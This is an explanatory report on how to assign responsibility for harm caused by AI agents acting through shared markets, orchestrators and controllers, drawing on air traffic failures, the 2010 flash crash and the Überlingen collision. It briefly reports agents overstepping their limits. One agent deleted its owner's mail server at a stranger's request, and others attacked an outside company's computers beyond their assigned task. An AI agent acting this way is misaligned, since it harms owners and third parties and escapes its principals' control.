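# Who is responsible when AI agents cause harm through a shared coordination system

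## Coordination layers, their failures and the meanings of responsibility

AI agents are computer programs that pursue a goal over several steps with little human direction. Many act through systems they share with other agents, such as a marketplace where they buy and sell, a traffic controller that directs their movements, or software that divides work among them. Sometimes these agents together cause harm even though each one did its job. Engineers, lawyers, economists and philosophers all ask who is responsible for such harm, but they do not always mean the same thing by "responsible".

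An agent is a program that works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes the loop in three steps: the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has and observes the result, then starts again. A language model that only answers a question is not an agent by this definition, but it becomes one when the software around it lets it book a van, check whether the booking went through and try elsewhere if it did not. Self-driving cars and rule-based automation also have loops, so the term covers programs far simpler than today's language models, such as those that trade shares.

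A coordination layer is the shared system through which agents find, instruct, pay or avoid one another. Its operator is whoever runs it day to day, and its participants are the people and firms whose agents act through it. The agents themselves do not count as participants because the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit can make a person more careful, but, as Reid and colleagues point out, such deterrents do not apply to an agent.

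### Four kinds of coordination layer

A controller gives instructions. For example, NATS, the company that controls en route flights over the UK, can limit how many aircraft enter a sector of airspace, and airlines must fit their flights to the limit.

A market coordinates agents by matching their offers, without giving orders. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two personal assistants that want the same holiday accommodation for the same date and approach it through a third agent. They bid, and the winner pays the assistant that gives way, which can then spend the payment on another request that matters more to its user.

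An orchestrator splits a task, hands the parts to several agents and combines their results. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. Agent A asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, agent D runs code on those figures to find trends, and A writes the summary. If C misreads a figure, the mistake can pass through D's analysis into the report A delivers, with no sign that anything went wrong.

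A protocol does the least coordination because it only defines the messages. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, defines how an agent connects to outside tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from 2025, defines how agents from different makers exchange requests. Neither specifies which agent should get a job or how many requests are too many.

| Coordination layer | Who designs it | Who runs it | Who takes part |
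|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | The control body and its software suppliers | The control body | Airlines, drone firms and others whose craft obey it |
| Market | The exchange or platform company | Usually the same company | Buyers and sellers whose agents trade there |
| Orchestrator | A software company, or the user's own engineers | The firm that deploys it | That firm, and any outside providers of the specialist agents |
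| Protocol | The company or standards group that publishes it | Often nobody; each user runs its own copy | Anyone whose agent follows the rules |

In practice these layers are combined. An orchestrator may direct agents that trade in a market through a protocol, so a single booking can involve several designers and operators.

A party's options for dealing with a failure depend on how far its authority reaches. Reid and colleagues use this to sort deployments into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations accept common rules, such as a marketplace's terms. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. With each tier, the firm that deployed the agent has less control over the remedies. Most companies still make limited use of linked agents. When the team consulted industry in mid-2026, it found coding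 tools that send out worker agents in parallel, but no firm that had deliberately linked different agents across its business functions. Agents can also end up sharing a system without anyone planning it. *Worse Together* (2026), a study of teams in which each user has a separate agent, gives the examples of queues where code changes wait to enter a project and a DoorDash group cart that several people's agents can fill at once. Its experiments showed that giving every user their own agent can by itself create coordination problems.

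### Malfunction, emergent harm and careless specification

A coordination layer malfunctions when part of it does something other than what its designers specified, as happened at NATS on 8 September 2026. In its preliminary report, NATS (2026) traced the failure to an old, previously unknown software defect that corrupted flight data when several very specific events coincided. The window in which this could happen lasted about a millisecond, according to *NATS report reveals one-millisecond software defect behind September air traffic chaos* (Harding, 2026). The failure delayed, cancelled or diverted more than 2,000 flights, although, according to NATS, neither the civil nor the military operators who relied on the layer had done anything incorrect.

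Emergent harm comes from the interaction of agents that each kept to their specification, much as a traffic jam can form when every driver obeys the rules. Reid and colleagues stress that such failures do not decompose into the failures of single agents, which means that a firm could test each agent on its own, pass them all, and learn nothing about what they will do together. Firms add to the problem by running many instances of one agent, because the instances tend to react alike. A rule to retry immediately after a failed request does no harm in one agent but can swamp the system they all depend on when a thousand agents follow it.

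It is uncertain how often this happens outside the laboratory. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, found only limited evidence of coordination failures in deployed systems. In October, *Worse Together* cited the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as serious harm by a multi-agent system. But that incident is a poor example of emergent harm, because the agents attacked an outside company's computers, which was not part of their assigned task.

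An agent that works as specified may still be a bad agent, because people can write specifications carelessly. Suppose a firm instructs its agent to secure a delivery as fast as possible but does not specify what to do when the marketplace slows down. The agent will follow that instruction perfectly while making an overload worse. But a gap in a specification does not prove carelessness. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, observe that providing for every possible scenario would be impossibly costly, so some gaps will always remain. The fair test is whether the designer should have foreseen the situation, and what it would have cost to provide for it.

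An earlier UK air traffic failure, on 28 August 2023, involved both a departure from specification and a design that somebody later regretted. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK regulator, appointed an independent panel to investigate, and the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes what happened. An airline filed a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol, the European body that distributes flight plans, added waypoints to it during normal processing. The NATS software then searched for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan, and accepted a third, DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the flight appeared to leave the UK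 before entering it.

The software treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep bad data from reaching controllers. The backup ran the same software, processed the same plan and also disconnected. Both had disconnected within about 20 seconds. Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, at roughly 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 at busy times. A separate message system kept the plan at the head of its queue and sent it again whenever engineers restored the connection, which shut the software down again. The panel found that both systems in this loop were "operating as they were designed to do".

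The failure began with a malfunction. NATS had specified that the software must handle duplicate waypoints, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, missed this rule when it wrote the code. The rest of the failure followed from the system's design. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that a flight plan that had just disabled the main system should not have gone on to the backup. NATS defended the shutdown itself as the safest choice, since the software could not tell whether one plan or many were corrupt. Hindsight is weak evidence of carelessness. The failure to implement and test the rule on duplicate waypoints is much stronger evidence, because NATS had already written the rule down.

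### Five senses of responsibility

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge. Those who might be responsible include the owner, the person who made the request, the organisation that deployed the agent, the developers who gave it unrestricted access and the company that trained the model. Choosing among them is hard, partly because "responsible" has at least five meanings, and each may apply to a different party.

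Causal responsibility is a factual question about whose actions contributed to the outcome. Role responsibility consists of duties that exist before anything goes wrong, such as an air traffic controller's duty to keep aircraft apart. Moral blame requires a fault, and usually also that the party could have known better and acted otherwise. Legal liability is an obligation to pay or to suffer a penalty, and the law can place it on someone who did nothing wrong. Accountability is a duty to explain events to those entitled to ask. Writers on AI often address only one of these. Gabison and Xian, for instance, define liability as legal responsibility for one's actions and expressly leave moral responsibility aside.

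In the 2023 failure, the five meanings of responsibility did not all apply to the same party. The airline that filed the Paris plan was causally responsible in the plainest sense, because the system would have kept running that day without that plan. Nobody blamed the airline, since the plan met every international requirement. NATS had the duty to keep the service working. The panel gave Frequentis Comsoft "a degree of responsibility" for the root cause but held NATS, as the service provider, ultimately accountable for quality control.

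Blame was the most contested sense of responsibility. Both companies maintained that no reasonable test would have revealed the problem, and NATS pointed to more than 15 million flight plans that the software had processed without it. This argument shows that nobody could have predicted the flight, but it does not explain why neither company's tests caught a rule that was in the design document and missing from the software. The CAA panel said it would have expected the tests to catch this. Johan Lundgren, then chief executive of easyJet, instead blamed a "lack of planning" at NATS, in a statement that Zawya carried. The supplier praised the engineers on duty for their diligence under pressure.

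Airlines bore about £65 million of the total cost, which the panel estimated at £75 million to £100 million, because they had to look after stranded passengers whatever the cause of the disruption. NATS faced a penalty of about £1.8 million for missing its performance targets. Many passengers had losses that they could not recover from anyone. The trade body Airlines UK protested that its members should not "carry the can" each time (Lancefield, 2023, *Airlines call for Nats to pay cost of air traffic control failure*). The panel agreed that the airlines were not at fault but declined to recommend unlimited liability for NATS, reasoning that the burden would be out of proportion to the company's revenues and would probably come back to airlines and passengers as higher charges. After the September 2026 failure, OAG's *Who Pays the Price of the Latest Air Traffic Control Failure?* (2026) noted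 that airlines again owed the passenger costs and could not recover them from NATS.

The duty to give an account extended to people who had neither caused the failure nor paid for it. NATS had to explain itself to the panel. A minister reported on the findings to the UK Parliament (2024), and the minister's department asked the CAA (2025) for a progress report. By the time it was published, 18 of the panel's 34 recommendations were complete. The process has started again for the 2026 failure. NATS sent its preliminary findings to the transport secretary and the regulator within eight days, and the CAA's own review should produce a first report by the end of January 2027, according to the German trade site airliners.de in *Britische Luftfahrtbehörde untersucht Softwareausfall bei Flugsicherung Nats*.

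### The delivery marketplace

The 2023 failure at least had a missing piece of code to point to. An invented case takes that away.

Seven firms deliver chilled food. Each has an AI agent that books vans through the same online marketplace, which can handle 100 booking requests a second. The operator has set no cap on how many requests a participant may send. One morning each agent sends 22 requests a second, 154 in total. Unprocessed requests build up at 54 a second until the marketplace overloads and loses bookings. Vans do not arrive, and $700,000 of food spoils.

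Every agent followed its specification. Each firm's 22 requests a second broke no marketplace rule and would, alone, have used less than a quarter of its capacity. No firm could see what the other six were sending. This is realistic, as Tomašev and colleagues note in *Virtual Agent Economies* that when many users and organisations control the agents, there may be no single party with access to the state of the whole system. The marketplace did not malfunction either. Its designers built it for 100 requests a second and did not specify how it should handle 154.

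Each firm also has a good defence, because the food would still have spoiled if that firm alone had stayed out that morning. The other six would have sent 132 requests a second, enough to overload the marketplace. With two firms out, the load would have been 110, which is still too much. Three firms would have had to stay out to bring it within capacity, at 88. Yet together the seven firms sent every request that caused the overload.

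The operator could have prevented the loss by itself, since a cap of 14 requests a second for each firm would have held the total to 98. But the operator sent no requests, and the missing cap would have hurt nobody if the firms had sent fewer. Philosophers call this difficulty in assigning responsibility the problem of many hands, and *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev and colleagues) predicts that it will make accountability hard to track wherever large numbers of agents interact. The owners of the spoiled food want to know who is answerable to them, whether that is one firm, all seven, the operator, whoever designed a marketplace without a cap, or nobody. If several parties must pay, the owners also want to know how the $700,000 divides among them.

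## The 2010 flash crash and whom investigators held responsible

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is the closest real event to the delivery marketplace. US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 36 minutes. The Dow Jones index was already down more than 300 points that day, on worries about Greek government debt, when it lost roughly another 600 in five minutes. It regained most of those 600 points within the next 20 minutes. The coordination layers were exchanges, and many participants traded through automated programs.

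The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees trading in shares, investigated the crash with another US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures (contracts that settle at a later date). Their staff published a joint report on 30 September 2010, the central document in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

### How the crash unfolded

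The flash crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. An investor who owns shares can sell E-minis as protection, because the sale earns money if share prices fall. The contract trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Traders place orders to buy or sell at stated prices, and unmatched orders wait in a list called the order book. A market is liquid when enough orders are waiting that a large sale barely moves the price. If few buy orders are waiting, the same sale uses up the highest bids and continues at lower prices.

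At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund group, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". No trader had changed its E-mini position by so much in one day that year, according to the staff report, which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes.

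High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very quickly and rarely hold anything for long, were among the first buyers. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, also bought the falling futures while selling shares or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. This spread the selling pressure from the futures market to the share market.

The high-frequency traders soon began to sell what they had bought. Between 2:41 and 2:45 the E-mini fell about 3%, and SPY fell with it. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders then traded largely with one another, which the investigators called a "hot-potato" effect. In one stretch of about 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

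All of this trading counted as volume, so it also sped up the sell program. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute. At 9% of volume, that corresponds to a market trading 30,000 a minute. If fast firms passing contracts back and forth raise that to 60,000, the program doubles its sales to 5,400 a minute, even though no new buyer has arrived. Albert Kyle, who co-wrote the study, wrote in the slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that this feedback probably increased the sale's effect on the price.

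By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini order book, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. At that moment a circuit breaker at CME paused trading for five seconds. It was set to trigger when waiting E-mini orders would otherwise execute more than six index points from the current price. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them, and trading restarted with an auction that set a single opening price. Prices then steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini had almost returned to its price before the drop.

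It is hard to know how much the five-second trading pause contributed to the recovery, because no one can observe how 6 May would have gone without it. But selling continued during the 23-minute rebound, when investors building up large positions sold more than 110,000 contracts and others bought as many. The market could absorb heavy selling once buyers were present, so the earlier lack of buyers helps explain the crash at least as much as the size of the sale does.

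Many individual shares kept falling after 2:45, even as the futures recovered. Trading firms' systems had paused automatically when prices swung, and some firms withdrew while people checked whether the data were right. Falling prices also triggered stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell a share once it drops to a chosen price. Some of these orders could be filled only at stub quotes, the extreme placeholder prices that firms post when they do not want to trade. A few well-known shares traded at a penny, and others at $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades across more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

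### Was the sell program careless?

Most of the programs did what people had set them to do. The sell program followed volume, the fast traders kept their holdings small, the stop-loss orders sold at their trigger prices, and the exchange paused trading when its limit was passed. The fall in the E-mini can be explained without any malfunction, though some did occur. For example, some New York Stock Exchange quotes reached the public data feed minutes late with time stamps that made them look current, which may have added to traders' confusion.

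Rob Daly, a trade journalist, criticised the sell program in *The Telltale Trade* as a "fire-and-forget algorithm", although he also thought the mistake could have happened to anyone, since the trader did not know the full depth of the market. CME's platform showed traders only ten price levels on each side of the order book. But the fund group did not need to see every waiting order, because it could have told the program to stop or slow down if the price fell by more than a set amount.

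The staff report says the fund group had used a different method for a sale of similar size within the previous year. In that sale, people and several programs worked together and took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, whereas the whole sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

The 9% rule itself can reasonably be defended. In ordinary conditions a busy market can absorb a bigger sale, so volume is a sensible guide to how fast to sell, and a program that keeps to 9% leaves the rest of the trading to everyone else. The data firm Nanex went further and argued that the fund group never sold directly into waiting buy orders, which would mean it had put less pressure on the price. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, in a study cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that about half the program's sell orders were market orders, which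 accept whatever price is available.

The specification looks careless if a designer is judged by what they should have foreseen and how easily they could have provided for it. A large sale into a nervous market can obviously push the price down, and a price limit is easy to add. But the group could hardly have foreseen that other firms' trading would also serve as a signal to sell faster, or that a share in a consulting company would sell for a penny. Carelessness about the sale therefore does not make the group responsible for everything that followed.

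### Why the explanations differ

In the joint staff's account, the large sale set off the fall in a market that was already volatile and short of buyers. This sequence explains the timing well, but it does not by itself establish how much each step mattered. The fund group could argue that the sale would have been harmless on a calmer day, and the fast traders that they only reacted to it.

Kirilenko and colleagues looked more closely at the fast traders. They used CME's audit trail, a confidential record of every E-mini trade and the accounts on both sides of it, for 6 May and the three days before. More than 15,000 accounts traded in that time. The team identified intermediaries as accounts that traded regularly but whose holdings stayed close to their starting level for most of each day and ended the day close to it. They classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders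 and the rest as market makers. They used only the three earlier days to classify accounts, so that an account's behaviour in the crash could not affect its label.

They then compared, second by second, how each group's holdings changed as prices moved. This relationship shifted during the crash for market makers, but they found almost no significant change for high-frequency traders while prices were falling. The high-frequency firms had neither panicked nor switched to a new strategy. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, whereas the selling program was selling 75,000, and Kyle concludes in his slides that such holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash.

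This sounds like the defence available to each of the seven delivery firms, and it has the same weakness. The fast traders may have behaved as usual, but shortly before the pause, as prices dropped sharply, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier. Their usual trading with one another also added to the volume that the sell program followed. Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from their comparison, because prices and holdings affect each other. They also point out that nobody in the E-mini market was obliged to keep offering to buy. The market's rules allowed this, so the operator's responsibility is also in question.

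The study and the staff report broadly agree, but they are not independent. The staff based part of their account of the E-mini on an early version of the study, and all four of its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

CME Group, the market's operator, published its own account four days after the crash. *What Happened on May 6th* (2010) compared trading in the E-mini with trading in SPY. By value, E-mini volume was about 300% to 400% greater than SPY's during the half hour of the crash, and near its peak it reached almost 800% of SPY's. CME presented volume as one indicator of how liquid its market had been. It also said that automated trading had helped to keep the futures market stable, and that it had found no evidence that high-frequency trading had played a role in the fall.

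Volume was a poor measure of liquidity that day, even if the figures are right. It was high partly because fast traders were trading the same contracts back and forth, and it peaked just as the waiting buy orders had almost disappeared. CME also had an interest in showing that its market had worked. The five-second pause is stronger evidence in its favour, because it triggered as designed and came just before the recovery. The share markets had no equivalent pause for single shares across all exchanges.

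In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, the CFTC's *Release Number 7156-15* (2015) gave a different explanation. It announced charges against Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, and alleged that his conduct had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. Sarao was spoofing, which means placing orders that you intend to cancel before anyone can accept them. A large fake sell order makes it look as if many people want to sell. Other traders and their programs lower their prices in response, and the spoofer can then buy cheaply.

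Sarao settled the civil case in 2016. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) describes a program he had commissioned, which kept several very large sell orders a few steps above the best price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that almost nobody could buy from him. On 6 May he ran it continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. New York time. Its orders grew to 3,600 contracts and made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the book. When he cancelled them at 2:40, they were almost as large as all the waiting buy orders combined. Until 2:45 he also placed other large sell orders by hand and cancelled nearly all of them.

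Kirilenko and colleagues could hardly have found Sarao's fake orders in their data, because their records covered only completed trades, not orders that never executed. His automated orders that day covered thousands of contracts, but only 81 of those contracts traded. The fake orders could therefore have influenced other traders while leaving almost no trace in the trading record. Whether someone finds a culprit can depend on which records they examine and whether they are looking for a sequence of events, a change in behaviour or a breach of the law.

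The settlement does not establish that Sarao caused the crash. He admitted that he had "contributed to an extreme order book imbalance". The order links that imbalance to the fall in prices by relying on the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which named a shortage of buyers, together with other events, as a direct contributor. No trial tested whether Sarao contributed to the imbalance or whether the imbalance contributed to the fall. The timing also casts doubt on his role, because the steepest part of the fall began just after he had switched the program off.

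FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*, a legal commentary, calls the claim that Navinder Sarao caused the crash unsupported. It argues that he did the same thing thousands of times, so his conduct on the day of the crash was a habit and did not cause it. The court record contains many uneventful examples. On 5 May, for instance, he kept 2,500 contracts of fake sell orders in the book for more than an hour and added over 25,000 more by hand, and the market did not crash that day. Spoofing on that scale was therefore not enough to produce a crash, but it could still have contributed to one when the market was already fragile and an enormous sale was under way. Nobody has shown whether the crash would have happened without him, so the evidence supports at most the conclusion that he probably made a bad situation somewhat worse.

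### Who lost money and who paid a penalty

An investor who held shares through the afternoon lost very little, since most prices recovered. The losses fell on people who sold near the bottom, including many ordinary investors whose stop-loss orders sold their shares automatically. Some of them got their money back because the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

The exchanges and FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, agreed to use their rules on "clearly erroneous" trades to cancel trades at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 p.m. price. This covered nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. The trades were erroneous only because their prices were absurd. In most cases neither side had mistyped an order, and the exchange had matched the orders correctly.

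The 60% threshold made a large difference to who lost money. Suppose that a share stood at $40 at 2:40. An investor whose stop-loss order sold it for $15 would have got it back, because $15 is more than 60% below $40. An investor who sold for $17 would not, and would have lost $23 when the price recovered. Buyers could also lose money. If a trader bought at $15 and resold at $30, the exchanges would have cancelled the purchase but let the sale stand. The trader would then have had to buy the share again at $40 to deliver it, losing $10.

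The exchanges chose the 60% threshold after the trades had taken place. The threshold protected the investors with the worst losses but penalised some of the people who had been willing to buy when the market most needed buyers. Traders who disliked the outcome had little prospect of compensation from the exchanges, because US law protects exchanges from private damages suits when they act as regulators.

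No regulator penalised anyone for causing the crash. The SEC and CFTC brought no case against the fund group over the sale, the fast traders over their part in the fall, or CME. Large sales and programs without a price limit were both legal.

Sarao's financial penalties were based on his gains from market manipulation, not on the damage from the crash. The Illinois court ordered him to give up $12.87 million, the amount it found he had earned from three spoofing techniques between 2010 and 2015, and to pay a civil penalty of twice that, $25.74 million. The money went to the government, and investors who had sold at the bottom received none of it under the order.

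In the criminal case, he originally faced 22 counts with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. In January 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. He had already spent four months in a London jail, and the government had asked for leniency because of his "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

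### Price bands for single shares

The SEC and the exchanges changed trading rules more readily than they assigned blame for the crash. Their first step was a trial circuit breaker for companies in the S&P 500. If a share rose or fell by 10% or more within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. A drawback was that the pause began only after somebody had traded at the bad price.

Its replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, prevents such trades. The system sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% in either direction during most of the day. If the average is $40, the exchanges may not execute trades below $38 or above $42. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes so that buyers and sellers can return. The exchanges filed the plan in April 2011,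 and the SEC approved it as a pilot in May 2012 and permanently in April 2019, according to the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*.

This puts a duty on the operators regardless of fault. An exchange must have procedures that stop trades outside the band, whether the cause is a carelessly written program, a spoofer or many well-designed programs reacting to one another. The exchanges run the plan through a committee on which each has a representative, and new exchanges must join. The SEC (2026) noted that it made joining the plan a condition when it approved the Texas Stock Exchange in 2025.

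In August the SEC (2026) approved extending the price bands to new overnight trading sessions, which exchanges expect to begin on 6 December 2026. Fewer people are likely to be watching during those hours, and fewer orders are likely to be waiting. The SEC received no comments on the proposal, and the overnight bands will be introduced in phases. The exchanges that run the LULD Plan believe the mechanism has reduced the harm from sudden price movements. They are judging their own system, but the claim is plausible for the penny trades of 2010, which the bands would now block.

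The bands offer only partial protection. On 24 August 2015, while the pilot was running, the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of the shares they held. Limit Up-Limit Down also applies only to shares and similar securities. The 2010 crash began in futures, where CME has its own safeguards, so the bands would have dealt mainly with the second half of the crash.

### The consolidated audit trail

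The other reform was meant to make future investigations easier. In 2010 the regulators had no single record of trading across the US share markets, and their staff needed almost five months to produce the final report. The SEC responded by ordering the exchanges and FINRA to build the consolidated audit trail, which records every order and trade and the brokers behind them, according to InvestmentNews in *Court strikes down SEC CAT funding plan, puts broker-dealer costs under fire* (2025). Because it includes orders that never execute, it can reveal spoofing that a record of completed trades would miss. But it covers shares and options, not futures, so it would not have contained Sarao's E-mini orders.

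The duty is to keep records, and the argument since has been about who pays for them. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding model that let the exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. A federal appeals court struck it down as arbitrary in July 2025 but left the audit trail itself in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). In March 2026 the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) introduced a two-year model that divides the cost of each transaction equally among the exchange or other self-regulator, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, as FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains.

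The American Securities Association, a trade body, and the trading firm Citadel Securities have challenged the new order in the same court. In May 2026 SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade association, asked to file a brief supporting them (*Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae*, 2026).

The SEC has meanwhile made the system cheaper by loosening its requirements. It granted the exchanges a first set of exemptions in September 2025. Further changes in March 2026 relaxed processing deadlines, capped spending and allowed the exchanges to delete data more than three years old, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). The SEC expects these changes to save at least $50 million a year compared with the 2025 budget.

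The saving can make it harder to establish responsibility later. The CFTC filed its complaint against Sarao almost five years after the crash. If investigators took that long to suspect a spoofer in the share markets today, the exchanges could already have deleted the order records that would prove the spoofing.

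## Who answers for collisions in air and drone traffic

After the flash crash, US regulators gave the exchanges a duty to block extreme prices. Aviation authorities try to assign such duties before an accident. For most of an airline flight, the rules make a specific person responsible for keeping the aircraft away from others, so after a collision investigators can start by asking whether that person did the job. This approach worked only partly for two collisions, one over southern Germany in 2002 and one near Washington in 2025.

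### How the duty passes between controllers, pilots and the onboard system

In controlled airspace, air traffic controllers normally have the duty to keep airliners apart. They track the aircraft on radar and instruct pilots so that the aircraft stay a minimum distance apart, horizontally or vertically. Pilots must follow those instructions and also look out for other aircraft as far as conditions allow.

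A controller can hand the duty of keeping aircraft apart to a pilot through a procedure called visual separation. The controller points out a nearby aircraft, the pilot reports having it in sight and asks to stay clear of it by eye, and the controller approves. This lets aircraft pass closer together than radar separation would allow, so a busy airport can handle more of them. But the controller cannot check which aircraft the pilot is looking at.

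The last safeguard is the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), an onboard device that works independently of the ground. It first warns the crew about nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an order to climb or descend. The devices on two converging aircraft coordinate so that one orders a climb and the other a descent. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident bureau's account of the 2002 collision, calls TCAS a system of last resort whose advisories take priority over a controller's instructions.

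Under the procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, a controller stops being responsible for separating an aircraft once its pilot reports manoeuvring in response to an advisory. The controller becomes responsible again when the conflict is over. Both this handover and visual separation depend on pilots and controllers hearing and understanding each other's radio messages.

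### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner of Bashkirian Airlines was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, 52 of them children. A DHL cargo Boeing with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles near the German town of Überlingen. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled that part of German airspace from Zurich.

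One controller was handling all of Zurich's traffic while his colleague rested, a practice that Skyguide's management had tolerated for years. He was working at two adjacent desks with different radio frequencies, and a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen was taking up much of his attention. Technicians were changing the radar system that night, and their work had disabled the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres and the visual warning of converging aircraft. He did not know that the visual warning was off. The backup telephone had a fault. A controller in Karlsruhe received a warning of the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried to call Zurich, but could not get through.

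The flight recorders let the BFU reconstruct the last minute almost second by second.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller instructs the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev has just begun its descent |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction and reports the other aircraft on the right, although it is on the left |
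| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a TCAS descent, which the controller does not notice |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. A copilot in the Tupolev, who had no assigned function on that flight, twice pointed out the TCAS order to climb. The first time, the instructor in command answered that the controller was "guiding us down". The crew's rules did not make clear which instruction to follow. Their airline's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but the flight rules also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. The BFU thought the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first, only seven seconds before it.

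The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against their TCAS advisory. It also identified systemic causes: international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and Skyguide had failed to keep its desks staffed at night. It found that the Boeing's pilots had reacted correctly. Skyguide accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

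By law, the BFU investigates only to prevent future accidents. Its findings on cause do not determine who is guilty or who must pay, and several courts later answered those questions differently.

### What the courts decided about Überlingen

Swiss prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees with negligent manslaughter over the 2002 Überlingen collision. In September 2007 a court in Bülach convicted four of them, according to SKYbrary's *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* (2022). Three managers received suspended one-year prison sentences, and the leader of the maintenance project received a suspended fine. The court acquitted the other four, including the controller who had been resting, partly because working with a single controller in light traffic was common practice. Nobody appealed. The controller at the desk was never tried because a man who lost family in the crash killed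 him in February 2004.

The judges found that the convicted employees could have corrected known safety problems but failed to. *The Überlingen Case* (Starrantino and Finocchiaro, 2012) treats the convictions as part of a shift in criminal blame from the people closest to an accident towards management. The managers' role explains the result well, since managers, rather than controllers, can roster a second person for the night shift. Prosecutors did not charge the head of Skyguide, on the grounds that he had not known how the centre was working and had no direct responsibility for it. That reasoning protects a chief executive who asks few questions. A duty to find out would deal with this, but only if it is written into the role.

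Bashkirian Airlines sued Germany for its own losses. Germany argued that the Swiss controllers should be liable, according to RFE/RL's *Germany Ordered To Pay Russian Airline For 2002 Collision* (2006). In July 2006 a court in Konstanz rejected that argument, holding that Germany had never effectively transferred "the sovereign task of securing air space" to Switzerland, as DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006) reported. Germany therefore could not pass the liability on to Skyguide, according to Business Recorder. Germany appealed, and the two sides settled in 2013 before a higher court had ruled. The Konstanz decision is weak precedent, but its reasoning matters for any shared system run by a contractor, because the party that delegated the work may still be legally responsible for it.

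In Barcelona, families of 30 of the dead sued Honeywell and ACSS, the companies that made the TCAS units. The case reached Spain's highest court, which ruled in January 2015. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 649/2014* (2015) addresses alleged defects in the device's design, its manufacture and the information for pilots.

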